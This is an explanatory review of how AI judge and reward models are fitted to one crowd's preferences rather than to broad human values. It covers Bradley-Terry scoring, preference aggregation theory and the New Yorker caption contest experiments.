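# Aligning AI judges with one crowd's preferences rather than with general human values

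## What a judge model is and whose preferences it can match

A judge model is an AI model that scores or compares pieces of work, such as answers to a question, short stories, or jokes. Companies and researchers use these models because paying people to read everything is slow and expensive. They usually check a judge by counting how often it agrees with a group of people who have already voted. When the work has no correct answer, how often they agree depends on who voted.

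*The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest is a much-studied example. The magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in thousands of captions, and readers also rate the entries "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones, pairs of captions, one from the readers' top ten and one ranked around thousandth. The model chose the top-ten caption in 67.3% of pairs.

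*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) reproduces another model's reasoning about a cartoon in which two cowboys come across a broken espresso machine in the desert. The model had to choose between the captions "Grounds still warm..." and "Follow the plastic." Partway through its training, it picked "Follow the plastic", reasoning that this caption carried the absurdity further. After a later stage that rewarded it partly for picking the caption the crowd preferred, it picked "Grounds still warm...". A closer look at the drawing can establish whether it contains an espresso machine, but not which caption is funnier. The only fact to appeal to is how the readers rated the two captions, and other readers might have rated them the other way round.

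### What people use judges for

One use of a judge model is ranking other models. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released more than 250 million reader votes on 2.2 million captions, and used both GPT-4 and human judges to rank captions that models had written. A judge can also select outputs. A model writes many captions for a cartoon, the judge compares them, and only the winner is shown. Zhou and colleagues propose their own caption judge for this job, and call a judge in that role a verifier. The judge can also serve as the reward in training, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Bias in the judge does the most damage in training because it changes how the model behaves, whereas in a ranking it puts a model in the wrong place.

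Vural and colleagues used judges in this last way, alongside the vote. Their model earned one reward for picking the crowd's caption and another for keeping to the required format. One judge then checked the model's reasoning against a list of up to ten details in the cartoon, and a second marked the chosen caption on five yes-or-no points of style, such as wordplay and everyday phrasing. The judges' rewards counted only if the model had picked the crowd's caption, so even a careful defence of the less popular caption earned nothing from them.

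In mathematics or programming, a developer often doesn't need a judge's preferences, because a program can check the answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training models with human feedback, describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists, and gives two short poems about an optimistic goldfish as an example. Some researchers try to work around the lack of a right answer. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained models on the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which words on a board it points to. Right guesses raise a clue's score and wrong ones lower it, so nobody has to judge whether the clue was good. But the partner in this training was always the same Google model, so a good clue meant one that this particular model could follow.

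For captions, stories and most advice nobody has found even that much of a check, and agreement with people is what remains.

### Three forms of judge

A prompted judge is the easiest kind to set up, because it needs only a general-purpose language model and a prompt containing an instruction and the two items to compare. In their basic version, Zhou and colleagues told the model it was a judge for the caption contest, showed it five pairs with the funnier caption marked, and asked it to answer only A or B for a new pair. The model gets no further training, so its standard comes from what it learned earlier and what the prompt adds.

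Developers train a reward model on many pairs of items in which people picked one over the other. The model learns to score each item with a single number that tends to be higher for the items people picked. It outputs only the number, without reasons, but it is quick, which matters when a training run needs many judgments.

A generative judge writes its verdict as text. The verdict may be a single letter, as with the version of GPT-4o that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on 5,580 caption pairs. The judge may also write out a chain of thought first. The model of Vural and colleagues describes the scene, identifies what is odd about it and works through each caption before answering. Prompted judges are generative too, but the separate name is useful for models trained to give verdicts.

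### From choices to a score, and from a score to a grade

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952 that carries the names of its authors, Bradley and Terry. Write r(A) for the score of item A. Then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A reward model that gives caption A a score of 1.2 and caption B a score of 0.2 predicts a 73% chance that a voter picks A, because the difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the voter picked A and 1.31 if the voter picked B, in which case training pushes the two scores closer together.

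The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.2 doesn't measure an absolute amount of funniness. The formula also has no term for the voter, so an item has the same score whoever is voting, which is awkward when the choices come from groups that differ. Lambert points out that this one score reflects tone, length and taste, but also the labellers' culture and the interface they used.

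Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the item that the crowd preferred. Guessing scores 50%. The highest possible score depends on whether the judge is compared with the majority or with individual voters. If 73 of every 100 voters prefer A, a judge that always answers A agrees with the majority every time but with only 73% of individual voters, and no judge can do better on that pair. A score of 73% could therefore be mediocre against majorities or the best possible against single votes. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. The prompted GPT-4o scored 67.3% on captions ranked about a thousand places apart, but only 53.9% when they came from places 30–39 and 300–309.

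AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a judge that gives each item a score ranks well-liked items above less-liked ones. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen well-liked item above a randomly chosen less-liked one, so guessing gets 0.5. Suppose a judge gives three well-liked stories 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two less-liked ones 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a well-liked story with a less-liked one, and the judge orders five of them correctly and one incorrectly (0.4 against 0.5), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The result depends on the cutoff someone chooses for "well-liked".

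Both measures count the crowd's verdict as the correct answer, though it is only the crowd's opinion. *Anamnesis* (2026) reprints two captions for a cartoon about a house sale. One promises "sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center". The other, "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today", is labeled "GT", the usual abbreviation for ground truth. The pair comes from the benchmark in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022), which had warned that the magazine's selections are not ground truth for funniness and that disagreement about what is funny is "expected and valid".

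### Three targets under one word

Testing a judge model by its agreement with people requires specifying which people. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem to two readers, one who likes fast plots and clear endings and one who likes introspection and ambiguity. A judge that gives a high mark to a quiet story with an open ending agrees with the second reader and disagrees with the first.

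"Aligning" a judge may refer to any of three targets. The narrowest is the votes of one crowd, such as a magazine's readers or a forum's members. The second is broad human preference, which is what a wide sample of people would choose if asked. The third is human values, meaning what people have good reason to want or endorse, which their choices may not show.

An invented case shows how the three can differ. A newcomer to a forum for amateur stock traders has inherited $20,000, owes money on a credit card, and asks what to do. One reply is a very funny joke, in the forum's own slang, urging a reckless bet on a single company. Another is warm, confident and neatly laid out, and promises a steady 12% a year. The third is dull and says to pay off the card and distrust anyone who promises a return. The forum's members rank the joke first, the confident reply second and the dull one last. A wide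 sample of the public prefers the confident reply, then the dull one, then the joke. The newcomer has most reason to want the dull reply and least reason to want the joke.

A judge that reproduced the forum's order exactly would have a pairwise accuracy of 100% against the forum. The same judge would get one pair in three right against the wide sample, and none right against the order the newcomer has good reason to prefer. Counting votes is enough to get the first two figures, but the third depends on a claim about what the newcomer has reason to want, which needs an argument.

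Lambert describes how the word "preferences" came to cover different targets. Alignment researchers wanted to optimise for complicated objectives like "human values", and preferences became central to training with human feedback because researchers could collect comparisons between two outputs. Practice has since shifted towards making models effective. Economists had objected to treating choices as preferences long before this, and Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that the two are not the same.

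Even a target as narrow as New Yorker humour can include groups with different preferences. Hessel and colleagues scored their models separately against the crowd's favourites and against the finalists picked by the magazine's editors, to allow for "different audience tastes". Three people who tried the same task agreed with the crowd 83.7% of the time and with the editors 64.6%. Part of that gap may come from the pairs, which differed between the two tests, but a single accuracy figure would have hidden it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation across seven fields, from mathematics to jokes. It distinguishes the verdicts of gatekeepers, who accept or reject each item, from the selections of experts, who pick a few winners from a pool, and from the votes of a community. A judge trained on any one of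 these records learns what that group rewarded. A paper submitted to a machine-learning conference can have all three: reviewers accept or reject it, a committee may give it a prominent slot, and other researchers may cite it.

### Predicting a taste and sharing it

A bookseller may know which thriller will sell this summer and still find it unreadable. A judge model can likewise predict voters' preferences without sharing their taste, if "taste" means only what the model picks under a given instruction. Its own verdict is what it picks when the instruction asks for the better item and doesn't mention the voters. Its forecast is what it picks when asked how they voted, which may differ from its verdict.

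Researchers have asked models both to predict which joke people preferred and to judge which joke is funnier, often without noting the difference. Hessel and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a prediction, telling it to pick the joke "rated as funnier by people". Zhou and colleagues asked which caption is funnier, although the five marked examples in the prompt gave some indication of whose opinion counted. Vural and colleagues used both wordings in one comparison. A model that read descriptions of the cartoons had to pick the joke that people had rated as funnier. Models that saw the images were told that people had found one caption funnier, then asked which one *is* funnier. The scores appear in the same table, and how much the wording affected them is unknown.

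Zhou and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o disagrees with the magazine's voters over captions because its own subjective reasoning does not fit their taste. They may be right, but a model could also get a third of the pairs wrong because it predicts voters badly, whatever it would pick for itself. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the pairs and examples fixed and changing only the question. Zhou and colleagues instead tried nine personas, such as a lawyer who grew up with the magazine or its cartoon editor, and did not ask the model under any of them how the readers voted.

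Human judges can also disagree with crowds. A professional captionist tested by Vural and colleagues picked every finalist correctly, but chose the readers' favourite in only 60% of the pairs with a wide gap in rank and 40% of those with a narrower one. They attribute this to experts valuing originality and craft while crowds prefer what is accessible. These figures are weak evidence of how far experts and crowds differ, because they come from one person on a subset of the pairs, and five experts in the study by Zhou and colleagues averaged 78% on similar wide-gap pairs. Conversely, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned by Hessel and colleagues matched the editors' choices 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.6% for their three untrained human testers. The model had learned to predict the editors' choices somewhat better than the testers did, which does not require a better sense of humour.

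The distinction also changes what "expert-level" means for a judge. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on the readers' caption choices, scored 82.4%, above their experts' average. But the experts' instructions were to select the funniest caption for the cartoon, so an expert who disagreed with the readers had still followed them.

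## What theory says about one score for many populations

A reward model gives an item the same score no matter who is voting. That would do little harm if people shared the same tastes and their votes differed only through random error. When their tastes differ, the score is a kind of average over the people who voted. Theorists have worked out what kind of average it is and which voters it serves badly.

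### How the mix of voters decides the verdict

Suppose readers are choosing between captions X and Y. Members of group 1 prefer X with probability 0.7, and members of group 2 with probability 0.2. In a crowd that is 80% group 1, the share preferring X is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

In a population split evenly between the groups, it is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The crowd prefers X and the evenly split population prefers Y, even though both contain the same two groups with the same tastes. X wins whenever group 1 casts more than 60% of the votes.

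*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that ordinary reward training aims at the pooled preference, which is the sum of the groups' preferences, each weighted by the group's share of the votes. Because the weights are shares of votes rather than of people, members who vote often count for more than members who rarely vote.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, when a share p prefers X, training moves the score gap toward ln(p / (1 − p)). For the 80/20 crowd, the gap is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about +0.41, so X scores higher. For the evenly split population, it is ln(0.45 / 0.55), or about −0.20, so X scores lower. A judge trained on the crowd will therefore get this pair wrong for the evenly split population. Collecting more votes from the same crowd doesn't help, because they only bring the gap closer to +0.41.

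### The ceiling on agreement, and what lies behind it

Even a perfect judge of the 80/20 crowd agrees with only 60% of individual votes, by always answering X. A judge given each voter's group could answer X for group 1 and Y for group 2, and would agree with 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 72% of votes. So of the 40 points of apparent noise in this crowd, 12 come from disagreement between groups and 28 from variation within them.

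The ceiling also depends on how many votes determine each label. If researchers draw three voters at random from this crowd and record the majority choice, X wins about 65% of the time, so a perfect judge scores about 65%. With 101 voters, a perfect judge scores about 98%.

Very different crowds can produce a 60% vote for X over Y. Everyone might waver, choosing X six times in ten, or 60% of people might firmly prefer X while 40% just as firmly prefer Y. In both cases, the score gap is +0.41 and standard reward training treats the votes for Y as mistakes.

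Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how often the dissent is real. They obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of chatbot answers that had previously been public only with combined labels. Setting aside pairs where people had only slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why. Length was the most common cause, contributing to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Errors in the answers contributed in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

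They also trained reward models, built on the small open model Llama-3-8B, to see whether the scores would reflect the disagreement. A model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning where annotators agreed and 80% where they disagreed. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, but left them almost equal. On HelpSteer2, training on individual votes produced a slightly wider gap, with 72% where annotators agreed and 68% where they disagreed.

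A Bradley-Terry model could give two disputed answers nearly equal scores, so the formula doesn't force this result. These models seem not to have learned which answers people would dispute, and larger ones might do better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had the model predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number, which raised the AUROC for telling disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16.

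### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. A voter's group is one example. Theirs is a chatbot that advises college applicants. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Poorer students then lose information they may need to afford college, while the majority gains only a little convenience.

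With more than two items, hidden context has a less obvious effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks items by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each item by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each item any score. Apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking, training stops adjusting an item's score when its predicted total wins across all opponents match its actual total. Items with more total wins therefore get higher scores, whichever opponents they beat.

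Suppose 51 voters rank three stories in the order A, B, C, and another 49 rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of voters who prefer the story in each row to the one in each column.

| Story | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.510 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 0.745 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.245 |

A beats both other stories head to head, but B has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes, with A's score set at 0, gives B about +0.71 and C about −0.80. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, although only 49 of the 100 voters prefer B to A. Without the comparisons involving C, which loses to both A and B, A would have scored 0.04 higher than B.

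The ranking isn't obviously unfair, since B is nobody's last choice and 49 people put A last. An editor who wanted to avoid annoying readers might well print B. But a judge that scores B above A goes against the majority, and researchers usually test judges on pairs like this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) classes this as a known failure of Borda-like rules, which can pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's caution that the analogy with voting is loose, because an election has a short list of candidates and a language model can produce an enormous range of related outputs.

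Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example, the 51 voters who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. B would then lose to C by 49 to 51, and A would win with a Borda score of 0.51, against 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B. Voters who knew that a company was training a judge on their votes could misreport their preferences in the same way to steer the judge.

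Pooling is sometimes harmless. An item's utility is the value a person gets from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item, with a mild condition on the distribution's shape. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet these conditions because the information matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

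Hidden context can also be the standard raters apply, not just who is voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They then had reward models score pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into saying something harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, and one trained on both kinds did so in 25%. Predicting a distribution of scores for each answer and using its low end reduced this to 13% in the best version, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A forum's archive may have the same problem if members upvote some posts for being funny and others for being useful.

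### One reward for groups that disagree

Chakraborty and colleagues turned the averaging problem into what they call an impossibility result for RLHF. The abbreviation stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. They prove a minimum distance between the parameters φ* of a single pooled reward and the parameters φ*ᵤ that would suit group u:

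‖φ* − φ*ᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D.

η(u) is group u's share of the feedback, and ε measures how much further group u is from some other group than any remaining group is. D limits the size of the numbers that represent each answer. The distance grows as the group's taste becomes more distinctive and as its share shrinks.

The captions show where the main part of this expression comes from. The two groups' probabilities of preferring X differ by 0.5. In the 80/20 crowd, group 2 has a share of 0.2, so its distance from the pooled vote is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, the difference between the pooled 0.60 and the group's own 0.20. For group 1 the distance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so the pooled score fits the majority four times as closely as the minority.

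A second step extends the result from the reward to the language model trained on it, which must do worse for group u than a model trained for that group alone. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, that the data are unlimited, that one group is uniquely the most distant, and that the language model gives every answer at least some minimum probability. Real reward models don't meet all these conditions, so the exact size of the bound means little in practice, but the averaging behind it doesn't depend on any of them. The penalty also shrinks to zero as the groups' tastes converge, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it.

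Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a single reward model on choices from two groups in different proportions. Its accuracy for each group was as follows.

| Majority to minority users in training | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the judge was already slightly worse than chance for the minority. But the "users" were GPT-4 following written descriptions of what to prefer, so the table shows what happens to groups with deliberately opposed tastes.

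Their remedy has two parts. First, an algorithm divides people among several reward models. It assigns each person to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle. Second, it trains the language model for whichever group is worst off at each step, a rule of maximising the minimum that gives MaxMin its name. In one test, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin training produced reviews that were positive and short.

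That test was easy because a review can be both positive and short, whereas no verdict on captions X and Y can satisfy both groups. A developer who wants to match one crowd can use the first part of the remedy, which produces a separate judge for each group. The developer has no reason to use the second part, which protects the worst-off group based on a view about fairness and will sometimes mean overruling that crowd.

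Separate judges also need enough data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that the MaxMin method served a minority poorly until it supplied about 20% of the data. They propose using all the votes to learn the features that matter to everybody, then using each group's own votes to learn only the weights on those features. Their bound on the error in a group's reward then shrinks as the whole dataset grows, not just the group's part of it. The approach relies on the groups having something in common.

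Mukherjee and colleagues also point out that it is hard to decide which group is worst off. Votes determine only the differences between a group's own scores, so they cannot establish that one group's 0.3 is worse than another's 0.5. Their assumptions about the form of the reward make the comparison possible, but a judge that serves one crowd does not need to compare groups.

### Distortion, or what votes leave out

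In the Pell Grant example, a judge could match the majority's vote perfectly and still choose the answer that does less good overall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large such losses can get. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and define distortion as

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility achieved,

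taken in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

In their model each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula of their own, with a number β that sets how reliably choices follow utilities. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

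(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Suppose people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34, so even the best method can guarantee only about 43% of the achievable average. Gölz and colleagues consider this "quite a reasonable worst-case guarantee".

The proof of the bound uses a population whose votes contain no useful information. With β at 4.6, about 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 81% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority votes for the special answer almost every time, while the majority votes against it only about 61% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, the votes on every pair of answers split 50 to 50, even though the special answer has an average utility of about 0.19 and each of the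 others about 0.08. Collecting one vote per person could not identify the special answer, however many people voted.

The bound rises with β, even though a higher β means more reliable voters, because inconsistent votes carry information about how much people care. People with a mild preference vote less consistently than people with a strong one, so averaged votes partly reflect intensity. If everyone always voted for the answer they liked better, however slightly, mild and strong preferences would look the same.

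The standard RLHF method does worse than this minimum. At the same β, its worst case is somewhere between 2.34 and about 5.5 when training doesn't limit how far the language model can change. Developers normally keep the model close to its starting point. When they do, the loss can grow exponentially with β if people voted on a very different mix of answers from the one the model usually writes. Nash learning, an alternative, achieves the minimum in both settings. It doesn't use scores, and instead looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average. These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose far less.

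*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the analysis to systems that have some information about their users. If the system can give different groups different answers, one method can achieve the same optimal bound for every named group at once, including groups that overlap. The guarantee improves for a group whose members agree. When nearly all of them share a favourite answer and the system is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

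They tried the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They looked at six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. For whichever group fared worst, the distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12. Nash learning raised the overall average but left the worst-served group worse off than random choice did.

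This is the best theoretical case for fitting a system to a particular crowd, because a group with a common taste loses less when its preferences are averaged. However, distortion depends on how much people value what they get, and pairwise accuracy does not measure that.

### Three pluralist targets

If one score cannot serve everybody, a developer has to choose another aim. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable.) A steerable model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a target population does.

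These definitions were written for models that answer questions, but they also apply to judges. Given captions X and Y, an Overton-pluralistic judge would explain why some readers prefer X and others Y. A steerable judge would choose Y if told to judge as group 2. A distributional judge of the 80/20 crowd would choose X in 60% of runs and Y in 40%.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual test, penalises the distributional judge. It agrees with a randomly chosen voter 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% for a judge that always answers X. A developer who selects judges by this test will therefore favour those that always side with the majority, even if the aim was to represent the crowd's divisions. The judge can avoid this problem by reporting a 60% probability for X, as long as someone checks the probabilities as well as the verdicts.

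"Aligned to a crowd" means steerable to that particular crowd. The developer may steer the model in advance, by training it on the crowd's votes, or during use, by describing the crowd in a prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts fitting a model to one culture or one user as steerable pluralism, and treats opinion surveys as tests of distributional pluralism. Steerable and distributional pluralism can overlap, because a developer who has chosen a crowd must still choose between matching its majority verdict and matching its spread of opinion.

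*Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the steerable aim to organisations that want a model to decide cases by their own policies. It holds that the model should adopt the policy itself, which is a stricter standard than reproducing the policy's results. In one domain it studied, models had similar accuracy even though they differed widely in how closely their decision process followed the policy. A judge could likewise match a crowd's votes for reasons the crowd would not recognise, and its pairwise accuracy would not reveal this.

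### How far real groups differ

Every result above takes the groups' preferences as given. If group 2 had preferred X with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, the 80/20 crowd would prefer X with probability 0.68 and the evenly split population with probability 0.65. A judge trained on the crowd would then favor X, which both populations prefer, so the difference in mix would not change which option it should choose.

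The experiments accompanying the theory don't show which case is typical. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote their groups' differences into the prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied real disagreement but looked for its causes in the prompts and answers, without sorting the annotators into populations. Brodkey and colleagues used real people's ratings of coffee, but chose some of the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average. To learn whether a magazine's readers can stand in for the wider public, someone has to show both populations the same items and compare their choices.

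## The New Yorker caption contest experiments

The New Yorker's caption contest lets researchers compare how two audiences judge the same entries. The magazine's editors choose three finalists each week, and visitors to a website rate the wider pool of captions. Researchers have tested judges of humour on these ratings for years, and in 2025 Zhou and colleagues used them to ask whether a model's trouble with captions is a matter of taste.

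### How the crowd ranks thousands of captions

A contest attracts about 7,000 captions and between 500,000 and a million ratings, according to slides by Zhang and colleagues. "Funny" counts as three points, "somewhat funny" as two and "unfunny" as one, and a caption's rank depends on its average score.

The website chooses which captions to show next with a bandit algorithm, which uses the ratings so far to favour captions that could still turn out to be the funniest. Leading captions collect 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, while captions with little chance of winning get fewer than 100. An even split would give each caption roughly 70 to 140.

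The top of the ranking is more reliable than the rest because the captions there receive more ratings. If a caption's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, its average is accurate to within about 0.03 points after 2,500 ratings and about 0.13 points after 100, with 95% confidence. Two captions far down the list can therefore end up in the wrong order by chance, and a judge that ordered them correctly would be marked wrong.

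The standard test avoids most of this problem by pairing a caption ranked 1–10 with one ranked 1000–1009. Zhou and colleagues added a harder version that pairs ranks 30–39 with ranks 300–309, where some of a judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the ranking. Neither version closely resembles a verifier's task, because a verifier may have to choose among candidates that are all about equally good.

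The raters also like the contest enough to spend time rating other people's jokes, so they are not a random sample of the magazine's readers. A judge trained on their votes learns the raters' preferences.

### Editors, crowd and punctuation

Hessel and colleagues built their benchmark from 14 years of contests. One of its tasks, matching, has a correct answer. The model sees a cartoon and five captions, four of them from other contests, and has to pick the one that belongs. People got 94% right and GPT-4, which Hessel and colleagues added in a later version, got 84.5%. On the ranking task, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd on 73.3% of pairs of captions and with the editors on 68.2%. It was about ten points behind the three human testers on the crowd's favourites and slightly ahead of them on the editors'. The ten-point gaps on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because matching offers five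 choices and ranking offers two, but GPT-4 clearly had trouble understanding the cartoons as well as predicting the votes.

Hessel and colleagues trained a model on this benchmark's captions without giving it any information about the cartoons. It agreed with the editors in 64.5% of pairs, almost exactly the human testers' score. This is odd because a caption's success depends on the drawing it goes with.

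A problem that Spangher and colleagues found in their own caption data may help to explain it. They collected 678 finalists and, from the same contests, 4,540 captions that the crowd had rated highly but the editors had passed over, along with 13,620 others. A simple classifier separated the finalists from the rest with an AUROC of 0.996 because it had learned to recognise typography. The finalists came from the magazine's own system and had curly quotation marks, while the other captions came from the rating website and had straight ones or none. Removing this difference cut the AUROC to 0.730, but others remained. Of the finalists, 85% ended with a full stop and 1.6% with an exclamation mark, compared with 69% and 12% of the other captions. After Spangher and colleagues removed these differences too, a classifier based on word counts could barely separate the finalists from the crowd's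 favourites, with an AUROC of 0.546.

Hessel and colleagues built their pairs differently and filtered out captions that were easy to recognise as weak from the text alone, so the size of any such leak in their benchmark is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues' pairs are less prone to this leak because both captions come from the rated entries, which the magazine had not edited for print. A judge could still learn from them that the crowd dislikes exclamation marks without learning anything about jokes.

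Zhang and colleagues also used their much larger set of ratings to test people from outside the contest. Workers hired through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, picked the crowd's favourite in only about 61% of wide-gap pairs. A former cartoon editor of the magazine had an easier task and chose the better of two groups of ten captions 94% of the time. Comparing groups averages out the luck of single captions, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much more the editor knew than the workers.

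### Three attempted repairs

Zhou and colleagues considered three reasons why GPT-4o's judgments might differ from the crowd's: missing information about what was in the cartoon, failure to interpret the joke, and different preferences in humor. They used 379 contests, set 100 of them aside for testing, and tried to fix each problem in turn.

The researchers first worked on the cartoon descriptions, which the judge read instead of looking at the drawings. GPT-4o had made mistakes in 89 of the 379 descriptions. It described one drawing as a turtle facing a snake, when the cartoon shows two snakes, one with the tail of a calf-like animal hanging out of its mouth. Human reviewers pointed out the errors and GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions, after which its accuracy as a judge rose from 70% to 73%.

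Zhou and colleagues next gave the judge explanations of why each caption was funny, written by o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. These raised its accuracy from 73% to 76%, whereas explanations by GPT-4o itself lowered it to 71%. A humour expert found that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke. Zhou and colleagues consider it paradoxical that models can explain captions so well and still rank them badly.

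The wording of their prompt makes this result less surprising. They presented each caption to o1-preview as "the winning caption" and asked why it was funny, even though one caption in the pair had ranked around thousandth. Explaining a joke on the assumption that it works is easier than deciding whether it works. The judge therefore received an argument for each caption and none against either.

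Zhou and colleagues aimed the third repair at taste, starting with persona prompting. They wrote nine descriptions of people connected with the contest and tried them on four models, each time including the five marked examples and o1-preview's explanations. GPT-4o scored 73.5% with no persona. The best of the nine, a white female lawyer in her fifties who had grown up in New York with the magazine, raised its score to 76.5%.

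The test had 200 pairs, so the gain was six pairs, from 147 correct to 153. If the two prompts produced different answers on 20 pairs, the lawyer prompt would have been right on 13 of them and wrong on 7. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, and Zhou and colleagues had nine chances to find one. The results for other models are no more consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best as a male lawyer, scoring 74% compared with 68% for no persona. Every persona made o3-mini worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose from 47% to 61% as a researcher in sociology and psychology. That gain is harder to dismiss as chance, but the model scored only 51.8% in a larger test that used each model's best persona.

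GPT-4o's score also fell in the larger test, from 76.5% to 67.3%. Choosing the best of several prompts tends to inflate a score, but that can't fully explain the drop, because even GPT-4o's worst persona had scored 71.5%. Either the 200 pairs were unusually easy or something else about the set-up changed. Other small gains are just as unstable. A prompt that called GPT-4o a judge for the contest and included o1-preview's explanations was used in both the explanation test and the persona test, and scored 76% in one and 73% in the other. That difference is as large as the gain Zhou and colleagues attribute to the explanations.

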